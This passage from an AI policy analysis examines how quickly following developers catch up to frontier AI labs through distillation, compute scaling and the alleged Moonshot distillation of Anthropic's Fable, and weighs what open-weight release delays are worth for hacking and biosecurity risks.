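The measured lags are mostly shorter than ten months. Efficiency may be improving faster than the older estimates suggest, or followers may put more of their compute into the final training run. Followers may also benefit from the leaders' work. Staff change jobs and take ideas with them, and a company that knows something is possible can look for it with more confidence. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several rivals had their own within months. But leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights.

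Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, helps followers more than leaders. The new model doesn't have to discover how to solve the problems by trial and error, because the answers show the working. DeepSeek did this openly in early 2025, using its reasoning model R1 to teach smaller models from Alibaba:

| Model | Parameters active per token | Hard school mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
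|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of its teacher's skill at the easier mathematics but lost most of the teacher's skill at science, where guessing alone would score 25 percent. Distillation can therefore copy one narrow ability with little compute, but it is much less reliable for copying a whole model. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that making a model reason well in many settings also requires large-scale training by trial and error.

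Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. At 30 tokens a second, one user would need more than four years to collect that many, but a thousand accounts working at once could do it in 37 hours. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a company that hosts its model can resist by closing suspicious accounts or offering its best model only to chosen customers. Neither measure works once a model's weights are public.

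### The charge against Moonshot

American officials say that Moonshot used this route. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, claimed to have information that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that he described an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, from the restricted Blackwell generation, and of using others in Thailand, probably for training. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones.

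Moonshot had not publicly replied to the White House's accusation by 23 July, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). Anthropic had already accused the company of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude models. If each exchange was about 1,200 tokens long, that would be enough text to distil R1.

Hamit reports that some experts doubted that Fable in particular explains K3, because the two launches were so close together. Because of the June export order, the public could use Fable for fewer than 20 days before Moonshot introduced K3 on 16 July. That is long enough to collect billions of tokens for the last stage of post-training, but pre-training a network with 2.8 trillion parameters takes weeks or months, so Moonshot must have started it earlier. Fable may have improved K3, but it can hardly be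 the source of most of K3's ability. Older Claude models had been available for much longer.

Uren quotes two other sceptics. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, didn't think distillation could explain away K3's performance. His doubt is more credible because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and would gain from the opposite conclusion. Lambert thinks the effect of distillation is overstated and that changes in how developers train models are making it less important.

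If K3 depended mostly on distillation, American companies could slow the next such model by guarding their services better. If K3 depended mostly on GB300 servers, the weak point is the enforcement of chip controls. If it depended mostly on the work of Moonshot's own researchers, neither better-guarded services nor stricter enforcement will do much to slow the next model.

### Will the leaders' advantage shrink?

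So far the follower has always had a fixed fraction of the leader's compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make a stronger claim: even a developer whose budget never grows will end up close to the leaders. Their argument starts from a formula that engineers have fitted to real training runs:

loss ≈ 1.7 + 1,070 × C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and C is the training compute in FLOP, adjusted for better methods. The 1.7 is the loss due to the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Every tenfold increase in C cuts the rest of the loss by about 30 percent, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

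Gundlach and colleagues then imagine two developers who both begin with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. One spends $1,000 on every new model, while the other's budget grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

| Years | Leader's budget | Leader's loss above 1.7 | Follower's loss above 1.7 | Gap |
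|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The gap is widest after a little more than three years. By the tenth year the leader spends 336,000 times as much as the follower, but the gap has shrunk by more than half. In an older version of the formula, which has a smaller exponent, the gap is widest at about ten years.

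If this is right, controlling compute works only for a while. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", during which a few organisations are far ahead and can learn to make powerful models safe before everyone has them. After that, they think, governments would need to do far more monitoring or regulate other things, such as data, algorithms and new research.

The arithmetic is sound, but a small gap in loss need not mean a small gap in ability. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish the task 82 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish it only 12 percent of the time. Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their model, where the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps. They also concede that slight differences can decide a contest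 against an opponent, and that they are unsure what happens when models learn by trial and error and can go beyond imitating human text. Leading developers now do a lot of this training. K3 failed on all 41 Chrome flaws when it was close to the top of general rankings, and a comparison of losses would miss that kind of result.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, the best had nearly caught up with the best at any price on a widely used exam. But this comparison uses the price of running a model, and a cheap model may come from a company with an enormous training budget. To compare training compute, they had to use the number of parameters as a rough stand-in. They call the result inconclusive, with a gap that seems constant or growing.

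More efficient training methods have two effects at once, which Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguished in 2023. The "access effect" lets more people reach a given ability, and the "performance effect" lets those with the most compute reach new ones. If a better method makes training three times as efficient, a developer with 10²⁶ FLOP can do what used to take 3 × 10²⁶, and it will probably find out what such a model can do before anyone else. Epoch AI adds that some methods help more the larger the training run, and that developers spend most of their compute on experiments, so those with the most compute can also test more ideas. They may soon pull further ahead by using their best models for research.

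AISI's hacking tests support this view. The most capable models tested have always been hosted, and two of the largest jumps AISI has seen came in April 2026 from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A threshold on training compute would have covered both developers. It would be less reliable for specialised models, since a narrow ability can take far less compute than a general one. The American executive order of 2023 therefore set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences: 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general figure.

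### What a delay is worth

If new dangers do appear first at a few large developers, everyone else gets some warning. The warning's usefulness depends on whether the danger comes from being ahead of an opponent or from reaching a fixed level of ability.

Much of hacking is a contest between attackers and defenders, so a six-month lag in open-weight models can protect defenders for as long as the lag lasts. Defenders who can use the best hosted model in June can find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally good open-weight model around the end of the year, and by then the defenders have a better one. But defenders have to use that lead, and repairs have to reach the machines. A hospital that updates its computers twice a year gains little from a six-month lead. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before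 users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. The attacker did not need the best model, because the published fix showed where the flaw was.

A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus would be a different case. People do not become more resistant to infection when a better model comes out, so the old one stays as dangerous as it was on the day of its release until someone builds a defence. Suppose that laboratories, DNA suppliers and health services need 24 months from the first warning to prepare. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears after 5 months, the public is exposed for

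24 − 5 = 19 months

If rules stretch the lag to 12 months, exposure falls to 12 months. If nobody prepares, the extra seven months only postpone the danger. That delay is still worth something, but it has to end eventually. The catch-up figures suggest it would end within about two to four years of the first such model, when a few hundred H100s would probably be enough to train another. Running one might be easier still, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier's performance within a year.
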